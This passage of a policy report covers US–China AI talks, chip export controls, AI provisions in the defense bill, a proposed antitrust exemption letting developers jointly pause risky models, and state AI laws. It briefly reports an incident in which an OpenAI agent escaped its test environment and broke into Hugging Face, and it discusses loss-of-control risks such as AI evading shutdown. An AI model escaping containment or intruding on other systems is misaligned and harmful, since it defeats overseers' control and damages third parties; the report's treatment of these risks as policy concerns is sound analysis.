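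The Chinese account was different again. The state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The quoted words do not mention weapons and are closer to the frontier agenda's concern with loss of control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that the understanding on military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its written account of the meeting.

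The understanding also had no visible effect on the US position in Geneva that week. According to Antena 3, American diplomats told the CCW conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but they still did not commit to a binding treaty. Trump said during the trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he thought the technology needed careful watching.

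The understanding would limit what either army does only if the two governments agreed on which decisions it covers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The human involved in a decision might then do little more than approve it. Udinmwen (2026) noted in late November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

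## Are chip export controls the lever that both parties still support?

While Trump and Xi were discussing AI safety, the United States was restricting which AI chips Chinese companies could buy. These export controls require a government license to sell listed chips and chip-making tools to certain countries. They are the main binding federal rules affecting frontier AI that outlasted the 2025 policy change, and Republicans and Democrats in Congress both want to tighten them. Both parties support the controls mainly because of competition with China, and the controls put no safety duties on American developers. The Trump administration loosened the controls in 2025, but it and Congress have since begun to tighten them again.

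### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods need an export license. When it introduced its main AI chip controls in October 2022, its stated concern was China's armed forces. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites the "vast resources" China had mobilized for defense modernization, partly by putting civilian technology to military use.

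Whether a chip needs a license depends mostly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits used for each number

The strictest category covers data center chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area) is 5.92 or more. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the density test replaced a limit on how fast chips exchange data in October 2023. Without the density test, a buyer could get around the 4,800 threshold by using a larger number of small, efficient chips.

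| Nvidia chip | 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold | Review of sales to China since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 0.5 | Case by case |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 3.3 | Case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 trillion | 36,000 | 7.5 | Presumption of denial |

The speeds in the table come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), in which the think tank IFP argues against the sales. IFP writes that the H200 exceeds the threshold almost tenfold, but that ratio matches the 1,600 figure, not the 4,800 one. Nvidia designed the H20 for China so that it would stay within the limits.

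Officials normally refuse a license under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review has no default answer. The government can therefore open or close the Chinese market to a chip without changing the threshold.

The Entity List, by contrast, names companies that suppliers may not sell to without a license. A listed company can get around this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. Six weeks later it suspended this change for a year after trade talks with China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). The administration was willing to include at least some controls in a trade bargain.

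Controls on chip-making tools are meant to stop China from making the chips it cannot buy. In December 2024 the Biden administration extended these controls to more tools and to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. It also applied US rules to more goods made abroad, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. IFP estimated that Chinese factories would make 1–2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026 if Washington and its allies kept the tool controls.

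### How the White House loosened the rules

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, its most ambitious export control. The rule would have required a license to send advanced chips to any country, though Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners that qualified for an exception. Officials would normally have approved sales to many other countries up to a national cap and refused sales to the most sensitive countries.

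The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose weights are unpublished). According to its text in the Federal Register, it aimed to regulate the "global diffusion" of the most advanced models and of large chip clusters. This made it closer to frontier AI governance than the earlier chip controls were, although it governed where models could go and not how developers tested them.

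Technology companies disliked the rule. One trade association warned that it could help "the very rivals that the rule intends to constrain", according to Export Compliance Daily. The concern was reasonable, because a country that had used up its quota of American chips might turn to Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, after drafting and then withdrawing another global chip rule.

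In April 2025 the administration halted H20 sales to China by requiring licenses for them, even though the chip was below the export control thresholds. That summer it said it would approve the sales after all. Trump wanted the government to take 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, and later set a 25% fee for the H200, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Chinese regulators then banned H20 imports, apparently to help domestic chipmakers.

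In December 2025 the administration decided to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to China. Supporters of the decision argued that licensing could protect security without giving up the Chinese market to local competitors. If Chinese developers build their systems around Nvidia's chips and software, they remain dependent on an American supplier, and Nvidia earns money it can spend on developing better chips.

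IFP had argued against the sales just before the decision. It calculated that Chinese companies could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones at about 50% higher cost. This is a problem for any threshold based on single chips, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more. IFP also noted that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, did not plan to match the H200 until late 2027.

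The terms are in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which lets in the H200 but keeps out Blackwell chips. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- The sale must not delay any order from a customer in the United States.
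- Total shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half of those to US customers.
- An independent American laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to keep out prohibited users.

These conditions protect American supply and are meant to exclude military users. None of them covers how the buyer will test a model or what the buyer will do if the model proves dangerous.

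By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the figures come from licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released in November. Alibaba had permission to buy 75,000 of these chips and Tencent twice as many, although the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China.

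If all the approved chips had been H200s, their combined computing power would have been about 8% of IFP's estimate for all the Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200) and Blackwell chips in use worldwide at the end of 2025. That would have been a very large addition for China. But no chips had been delivered by May, so the decision had not yet caused the harm its critics predicted or won the market share its supporters wanted.

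### Renting chips, and the Megaspeed case

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without buying them. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in any country, and the bureau repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026, as Tolomia (2026) reported for Quartz. But the rules did not clearly cover renting time on chips in someone else's data center. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centers there served Chinese customers.

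On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued a rule to close this gap. Exporters now need a license if they know chips are going to a data center that gives companies from China, or the other 21 countries in the same restricted group, access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

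The limit is low enough to obstruct the training of frontier models. A TPP of 12 million is 1.5 × 10^18 eight-bit operations per second. At that speed a company would need 10^26 / (1.5 × 10^18) = 6.7 × 10^7 seconds, or just over two years at best, to reach the 10^26 operations at which Biden's reporting requirement applied. The limit applies to each data center or group of linked data centers, so a company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power in several places. Computing power split up this way would be of little use for training one large model but would work well for running finished models.

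Exporters also need licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is an American company that meets reporting requirements. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. Data centers that were already renting chips to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days to get a license.

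The rule may be vulnerable in court. In earlier guidance, the bureau had said that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends no goods or technology to the customer. It had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests it doubted its own authority, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. In its announcement, the bureau credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale's lawyers see as a sign of disagreement within the government.

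The Megaspeed case shows that enforcement is another weakness. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling of chips to China. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025 after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, according to the New York Times. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

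By then the case had become a political scandal. In late October the Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly. As Lau and colleagues recount, his return gave further momentum to lawmakers who wanted to write chip controls into law.

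### From the GAIN AI Act to three new bills

Congress had come close to limiting AI chip sales to China by law a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill. Nvidia then led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got the act removed from the final version.

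Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act soon afterwards. The original version would have let Congress review chip sales to China before they went ahead, much as it reviews major arms sales. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post that said the bill would limit the president's authority. The activist Laura Loomer warned that a Democratic House could use the review power to delay Trump's policy or approve sales he opposed. Mast called such criticism Nvidia's "lobbying talking points", according to Newsmax.

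By November 2026 the Senate's version of the next defense bill contained three chip measures, each with sponsors from both parties.

| Bill | What it would require | What remains open or weaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | A ban on selling Blackwell-level chips to China and other countries of concern, and limits on remote access | Reports disagree on how long the ban would last |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | The Commerce Department would still have to write the requirement |
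| MATCH Act | Allies' toolmakers would face limits like those on American ones | US officials must negotiate with allies first, and companies could service restricted tools with US permission |

The bills got the last committee approval they needed on 3 December, when Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them in the final package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Eastland, who reported this for Bloomberg, writes that the OVERWATCH ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues described it as permanent in the versions that circulated in November. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had passed the package.

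The bills would probably still become law. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and these bills had survived the stage at which the GAIN AI Act failed. Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to replace him in January, supported adding chip restrictions. The White House contributed the OVERWATCH provisions on overseas data centers but had not endorsed the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

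Some conservatives still objected. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) wanted Congress to pass the defense bill without measures he thought would harm the American chip industry. The MATCH Act would also be expensive for allies. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

Warren summed up her aim as "Don't send chips to China," but the OVERWATCH ban, as Eastland describes it, starts one generation above the H200, so it would apparently leave the administration to decide on H200 licenses. The ban would mostly turn Trump's existing policy into law, since he has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips.

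### Would slowing China make AI safer?

One argument for treating the controls as AI safety policy is that they give American developers and regulators more time. IFP estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce this advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. If American developers are far ahead, China won't overtake them during a short delay while they test a model or the government considers rules.

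But no export rule requires American developers to use the time this way. They could use a larger lead to build more powerful models sooner. The controls may even help them do so, because chips for China and the United States compete for the same memory and factory capacity. When supply is short, blocking a sale to a Chinese company can leave more chips for an American one. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority by law. The controls therefore partly move frontier development from China to the United States, and it is uncertain how much they slow it overall.

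Someone who fears that the Chinese army will use frontier AI has a good reason to support chip export controls. The case is weaker for someone who fears that developers will lose control of AI, because an American company could also lose control of a model. That person would have to believe that American developers are more careful, or that the United States will regulate them before China catches up.

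Export controls generally don't restrict American developers, with one exception. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which forced the company to withdraw public access to them. The department lifted the controls by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The episode shows that officials can use export law to restrict an American model very quickly. But members of both parties questioned the legal basis, and controls that are imposed once and then lifted give developers no standard to meet.

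A better safety argument for the Chip Security Act is that a record of where advanced chips are would help verify any agreement between the United States and China to limit the training of dangerous models. Such an agreement would need a way to check for secret clusters. One proposed way to locate a chip is to measure how quickly it answers a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometers of the server.

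Nvidia and other companies had said that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can report where its chips are. This weakens the technical objection, but it does not show that tracking would work against an owner determined to defeat it. Location data also does not show what a chip is computing, so inspectors would need other evidence to distinguish training a frontier model from ordinary commercial work. The system would not cover chips made in China.

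The most common objection is that the controls push China to make its own chips. Every Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia has a reason to help Huawei improve its hardware and software. IFP replies that Beijing has already decided on self-sufficiency, and that American sales would add to China's supply without slowing its chipmakers. China's ban on the H20 supports this view, because Beijing turned away American chips it could have had. IFP accepts that a complete ban might send more Huawei chips to China's best developers, who could improve Huawei's software. But good software would not help much while Huawei cannot make enough chips, so the argument relies heavily on the tool controls.

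The controls could also intensify the race that prompted them. If Chinese leaders believe the United States wants to keep them permanently behind, they have less reason to trust its safety proposals. So far this has not prevented talks. The bureau issued its remote access rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the meeting still produced the understanding on military AI that Bessent described. An agreement to limit frontier models would be harder to reach, because China would have to accept limits while it was behind.

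The controls do less for military AI governance than their origins suggest. They may limit the large models that an army uses to plan operations or analyze intelligence. But the main chip thresholds exclude processors that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not meant for data centers, and a drone can recognize targets with a much less powerful one. The controls also weaken one country's armed forces without setting rules for how armed forces may use AI, so they do not replace a treaty on autonomous weapons.

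### Did the White House break the consensus?

The two parties agree mostly on keeping the best chips from China. In a joint statement in November, Banks and Warren said they wanted to cut off the ways China gets advanced chips. Ricketts, the Republican sponsor of the MATCH Act, cited national security. The administration cited the benefits of American leadership in AI to justify the opposite decision, which was to allow H200 sales to China. People on both sides wanted the United States to win but disagreed about whether selling older chips would help.

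The White House broke with Congress in 2025, but only partly. The Senate had passed the GAIN AI Act with support from both parties, and the administration helped block it and then allowed H200 sales to China. But Trump kept the controls on chipmaking tools and refused to let China buy even the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* had calculated that the B30A would let Chinese companies build training clusters as powerful as American ones at only about 20% higher cost.

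The administration also began to tighten its policy before Congress acted. Its May 2026 guidance and November rule both addressed Chinese access to chips outside China, and it helped write part of the OVERWATCH Act. Some of this may have been a response to pressure from Congress and the Megaspeed scandal, so it is hard to credit either branch alone.

Legislation would make some chip controls harder to reverse. The bureau can change export rules without advance notice or public comment, and the H200 rule took effect on the day it was published. A future president could still reverse the remote access rule just as quickly, but would need a vote in Congress to end a ban written into the OVERWATCH Act before it expired. People who want to slow China are the most likely to gain from this. For those who want safety rules for all frontier developers, chip tracking is probably the most useful part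 of the package, though its value depends on how the Commerce Department writes the requirement.

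## What could Congress write into the yearly defense bill?

Members of Congress added the chip measures to the NDAA because few other bills reliably become law. The act sets defense policy and authorizes spending, but separate bills provide the money. Members often have a better chance of attaching an AI proposal to the NDAA than of getting a vote on it as its own bill. In 2024, Senate negotiators released a package of 93 amendments to that year's act, and Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024) described the act as one of the few remaining ways to pass tech policy before that Congress ended.

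So far Congress has mostly used the act to make the Pentagon set up AI committees, assess its systems and write reports. It has rarely used it to put duties on private AI developers.

### How a provision gets in

The House and Senate armed services committees write the first drafts of the defense bill. For the 2026 act, which is named for the fiscal year, the Senate committee approved its draft on 9 July 2025 and the House committee on 15 July, according to Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*. Each chamber can then amend its own version. Finally, a small group of leaders and negotiators settles the differences, mostly in private, and both chambers vote on the result.

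The negotiators released their compromise on 7 December 2025. It included a new Pentagon committee on artificial general intelligence and other advanced AI, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported the next day. Trump signed the act on 18 December, 11 days after the compromise became public.

Negotiators can easily drop provisions in the private stage, as they did with the GAIN AI Act after it had passed the Senate. The White House also made a late push to add preemption, meaning federal rules that override state AI laws. Republican leaders supported it, but it failed because members of the defense committees resisted (Insurance Journal, 2025). One of those members was Jack Reed, the top Democrat on the Senate committee, according to Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states' ability to regulate AI* (2025).

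Outside groups can also save a provision at this stage. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped a section on assessing military AI survive the negotiations. That claim is hard to check because there is no public record of who asked for what. But persuading a few negotiators takes far less money than persuading most of Congress.

Other committees also have a say. The chip bills, for instance, needed approval from the Senate Banking Committee. Rules for private AI developers usually belong to the commerce committees, whose leaders can object if the defense committees try to write them. This is probably one of the main reasons the act contains so few rules for those developers.

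### What the 2026 act requires

Legis1 and Lawfare describe the main AI provisions. The deadlines below come from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) and its entry on Section 1533.

| Section | What Congress required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1532 | The Pentagon may not use DeepSeek or other listed AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, though it can grant waivers | Continuing |
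| 1533 | A team must assess the Pentagon's major AI systems | Assessments by 2028; the team ends by 2030 |
| 1534 | A task force must coordinate "sandboxes", closed environments for trying out AI | Task force due in 2026 |
| 1535 | A steering committee must plan for future AI | Committee by 1 April 2026; report by 31 January 2027 |
| 6601 | The National Security Agency must write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage | Not a fixed date in these summaries |

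The steering committee matters most to people who worry about very advanced AI. Its members are senior defense officials who must forecast how AI will develop, follow rivals' progress, analyze threats and propose ways to reduce risks. Congress also told them to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) but did not define the term. According to Lawfare, it commonly refers to AI that could automate most jobs that require human thinking.

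The committee could study loss of control as part of these tasks, but it may not. The same officials must also develop policies for adopting AI, and they work for Hegseth, who wants AI adopted quickly. The committee must meet every quarter, so if the Pentagon set it up on time, it should have met about three times by the end of 2026. Its report is not due until the end of January, so it is too early to judge its work.

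The assessment team has a similar problem with independence. Its leader is the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whose office must also meet Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models and so has little reason to look hard for faults. The team also has to finish by 2030, although Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks it makes oversight durable.

Congress also protected some testers. According to Legis1, Section 1507 bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber red teams without congressional certification, which is a firmer limit than a request for a report. Hegseth had halved the main weapons testing office earlier that year.

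LawAI's list of notable provisions includes two others. One concerns waivers for autonomous weapons, which became more important once Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board gained the power to waive reviews. The other covers physical security and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems the Pentagon buys. This is about as close as the 2026 act comes to regulating frontier developers, and a company could avoid it by not selling to the Pentagon. Still, most leading developers want that business, and better protection for a model's weights would also help against thieves who aren't after the military version.

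### Speed and oversight in the 2027 bills

The House and the Senate committee started from similar drafts for 2027, but the politics were harder than the year before.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Committee vote | 44–12 on 4 June 2026 | 18–9 on 12 June 2026 |
| Floor vote | Passed 219–206 on 22 July | A motion to begin debate failed on 14 July, with 50 for and 46 against |
| Main AI oversight | A program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | More provisions on testing |
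| Main help for adoption | A framework for deploying AI models rapidly | Authority for a command for autonomous systems; a department-wide program for AI agents |

Senate Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the size of the budget, MeriTalk reported. AI was not the main reason for the split. Democrats could block debate because most Senate business needs 60 votes to proceed.

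Under the House's incident program, the Pentagon would report, track, analyze and fix AI failures in development, testing, purchasing or operation (MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*). Aviation became safer partly because investigators collected reports of near misses as well as crashes, and a similar record could help the Pentagon notice when the same fault recurs in different units. It would also help with the monitoring gaps GAO found in October.

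The program might produce useful evidence about frontier AI, because the Pentagon uses commercial models and a fault that a military user finds may also exist in the civilian version. But the program covers the department's own systems, so a developer whose model fails in a hospital or a bank would have no new duty to report it. Much of what the program collects would also probably be secret.

The House's rapid deployment framework would speed up security approval, put new models on the Pentagon's AI platforms sooner, and cover how the department governs them there. It fits well with Hegseth's own deadlines, as does the Senate committee's command for autonomous systems. The Senate text would allow the Pentagon to create this command but would not require it. More than three months before Hegseth announced plans for such a command, the committee said it hoped one would "encourage the Department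 to adopt the future of warfare", according to MeriTalk.

Members of both parties used the bills to speed up military AI, so Congress did not act mainly to restrain the Pentagon. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found the House friendlier to industry and the Senate more rigid, with more required reports. One narrow provision Field lists would limit private developers by stopping the use of government data to train commercial models.

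Another House proposal could ease the shortage of independent testers. The House Armed Services Committee considered authorizing regional test centers and a national list of test facilities the armed forces could use, including private and university ones.

### Can Congress make the Pentagon comply?

The Pentagon does not always follow statutes, as it showed in 2025 when it moved to close the civilian protection center. Congress would find it even easier to overlook a committee that never meets or a late report with little in it.

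Congress can respond by withholding money for something the Pentagon's leaders care about. In an example Field gives from the 2027 bills, officials would lose part of their travel budget until the secretary reported on progress in buying software. Lawmakers could set a similar condition for the steering committee's report or the AI assessments.

Congress can also end reporting requirements, and one provision in the 2027 bills would eliminate roughly 40 of them. There are good reasons for this, since officials spend a lot of time on reports that nobody reads. But anyone who persuades Congress to require a new report on military AI has to make sure that someone there uses it, or Congress may later eliminate that requirement too.

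### Stronger limits after the Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave Democrats a reason to ask for more than reports. In March 2026 Senator Adam Schiff of California was drafting what he called "commonsense safeguards" on AI in warfare and surveillance and considering the defense bill as a way to pass them, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). The language against blacklisting suppliers, which Congress was considering by July, also went beyond reports.

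Proposals like these had poor odds in the House Armed Services Committee because Republicans had the majority, and a vote to restrict Hegseth's use of AI would have looked like a vote against the president. The committee considered about 70 amendments, and most passed or failed along party lines, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

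The most useful limits would need little new drafting, because they already exist or used to exist as policy. Congress could write the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 into law, so that the Barrier Removal Board could not override them. It could also restore Biden's rule on human involvement in nuclear decisions. Both rules were Pentagon policy for some time, with no sign that they stopped it from building weapons it needed.

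The Pentagon could reasonably object that a statute without an emergency exception like the directive's could delay a weapon that troops urgently need. Lawmakers could address this by allowing waivers but requiring the secretary to tell Congress quickly about each one. The Pentagon could also object that definitions written into law are slow to change, so a badly written one could cover widely supported missile defenses or leave out a new kind of weapon. This problem is harder to solve, and it is a reason to put the review process into law and leave more of the technical detail to the Pentagon.

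### Permission to slow down together

The most important frontier AI proposal connected to the 2027 bill would have allowed developers to cooperate without imposing any duty on them. Antitrust law punishes competitors that agree to restrict what they sell, so two AI companies that agreed to delay a dangerous model could be sued even if safety was their only reason.

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, filed an exemption as an amendment to the House bill in June (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026)). Schiff and Republican senator Jim Banks introduced a similar stand-alone bill on 23 July. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

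The stand-alone version, U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect two kinds of cooperation:

- Companies could share information and help each other with listed AI risks.
- They could agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

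The listed risks include theft by China and other rivals, help with biological or cyber weapons, and damage to critical infrastructure. They also include AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes any of these outcomes more likely. These last two risks describe loss of control much more fully than the single example in Biden's executive order.

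The sponsors mostly presented the bill as a defense against China. Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) begins with espionage and "distillation", which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. Chinese actors had reportedly used tens of thousands of fake accounts to do this. Loss of control comes last in the list of key provisions, and the announcement gives little space to the fact that companies could agree to stop training a model. This framing helped bring together supporters who rarely agree, including Google, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

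To rely on this protection in court, a company would have to prove that it probably acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. That could be difficult, because a delay nearly always helps someone commercially. A company whose next model is six months behind gains from a six-month pause whether or not it also cares about safety. So cautious lawyers might still advise against an agreement.

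The government could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. It might argue, for instance, that a pause by American companies would let a less careful Chinese developer take the lead. Latta's version would give officials more freedom to intervene by letting the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission go to court if it determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive. Latta's version also protects exchanging information to coordinate a delay, while the Senate text expressly protects the agreement itself.

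In October the administration called the industry's request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by large companies to keep out competitors (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). By then the companies had asked for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, so the criticism may not apply equally to the narrower bill. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies had similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

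This worry is stronger for shared standards than for delays. If the largest developers agreed on expensive safety tests, customers might expect the same tests from small companies that cannot afford them. A delay gives any company outside the agreement a chance to catch up. The effects of either kind of agreement would be harder to judge because the Justice Department would have to withhold the companies' notices from the public, so a small competitor might never learn what the leaders had agreed.

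An antitrust exemption would help only if the leading developers wanted to slow down and believed the others would keep their word. The bill cannot make a company join an agreement or stay in one. But if several companies are each willing to slow down if their rivals do, fear of an antitrust case could be stopping them from making an agreement, and the government would give up very little by removing that fear.

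It would probably do less for the military agenda. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance are not on the bill's list of risks, so a joint refusal by developers to support them would probably not qualify. To qualify, developers would have to show they were trying to prevent a listed risk, such as a system that its operators could not shut down.

### What changes with a Democratic Congress?

Congress had not released the final text of the 2027 act by 4 December 2026, so the public did not know whether it would include the incident program, the command for autonomous systems or an antitrust exemption. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain in mid-November, mainly because of disagreements over total spending and Iran. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, expected Congress to settle the bill at the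 same time as defense funding (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). If Congress does not pass the bill before new members take office in January, the new Congress will have to start again.

Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Democratic committee leaders will write the first drafts of the 2028 bill, so limits on military AI that had little chance in 2026 could be in the text from the beginning. Republicans would need to win votes to remove them.

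Even if every Democrat agrees, the party still needs four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. But vetoing the defense bill is politically risky for a president, because it also contains military pay and other things his own party wants. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the 2021 act. He might not think a modest limit, such as a duty to report every waiver for an autonomous weapon, is worth another veto.

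Duties on frontier developers would be harder to include in the defense bill. Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports and government power to block the release of catastrophically risky models. Such rules would probably have to begin in the commerce committees, though their sponsors could still use the defense bill to pass them at the end of the year. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

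The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus may help with this. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched it on 19 November with 26 other founding members. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, points out that seven of the 26 are Republicans, which is notable given that the White House opposes regulating AI. Counting Moran, eight of the 29 members are Republicans, three of them from Utah.

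A caucus is an informal group that cannot subpoena anyone or send a bill to the floor. This one plans to endorse bipartisan AI safety bills, bring in developers and officials to brief members after serious incidents, and give members outside the responsible committees a way to take part (Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026)). Its founders' reasons for starting it include loss of control and the July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

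The caucus will probably help the frontier agenda more than the military one, because it does not mention autonomous weapons among its aims. It could still connect the two. Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican and founding member, already wins bipartisan amendments in the House defense committee, and Google has credited Whitesides with helping to lead work on the antitrust exemption. The Pentagon's steering committee must send Congress its report on advanced AI by 31 January, in time for these members to use it in writing the 2028 bill.

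## Could the states make the rules, and could Washington stop them?

California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI between September 2025 and July 2026. Developers must now give these states safety disclosures that the federal government no longer requires. The Trump administration spent much of the same period trying to override state AI laws, but none of these three had been overturned by late November 2026. A president cannot cancel a state law without an act of Congress, a federal rule based on one, or a court ruling.

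### Why military rules could not move to the states

The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and declare war, and it generally forbids states from engaging in war without Congress's consent. States also cannot regulate how federal agencies operate, a principle that dates from 1819, when the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a federal bank. If California required a person to approve every drone strike, the Pentagon would not have to comply.

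States have little room to apply pressure through their own purchasing either. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business in Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions. A state that refused to buy from makers of autonomous weapons might face a similar challenge. States control their own police, so they could ban armed police robots, but that is about as close as they can get to regulating military AI.

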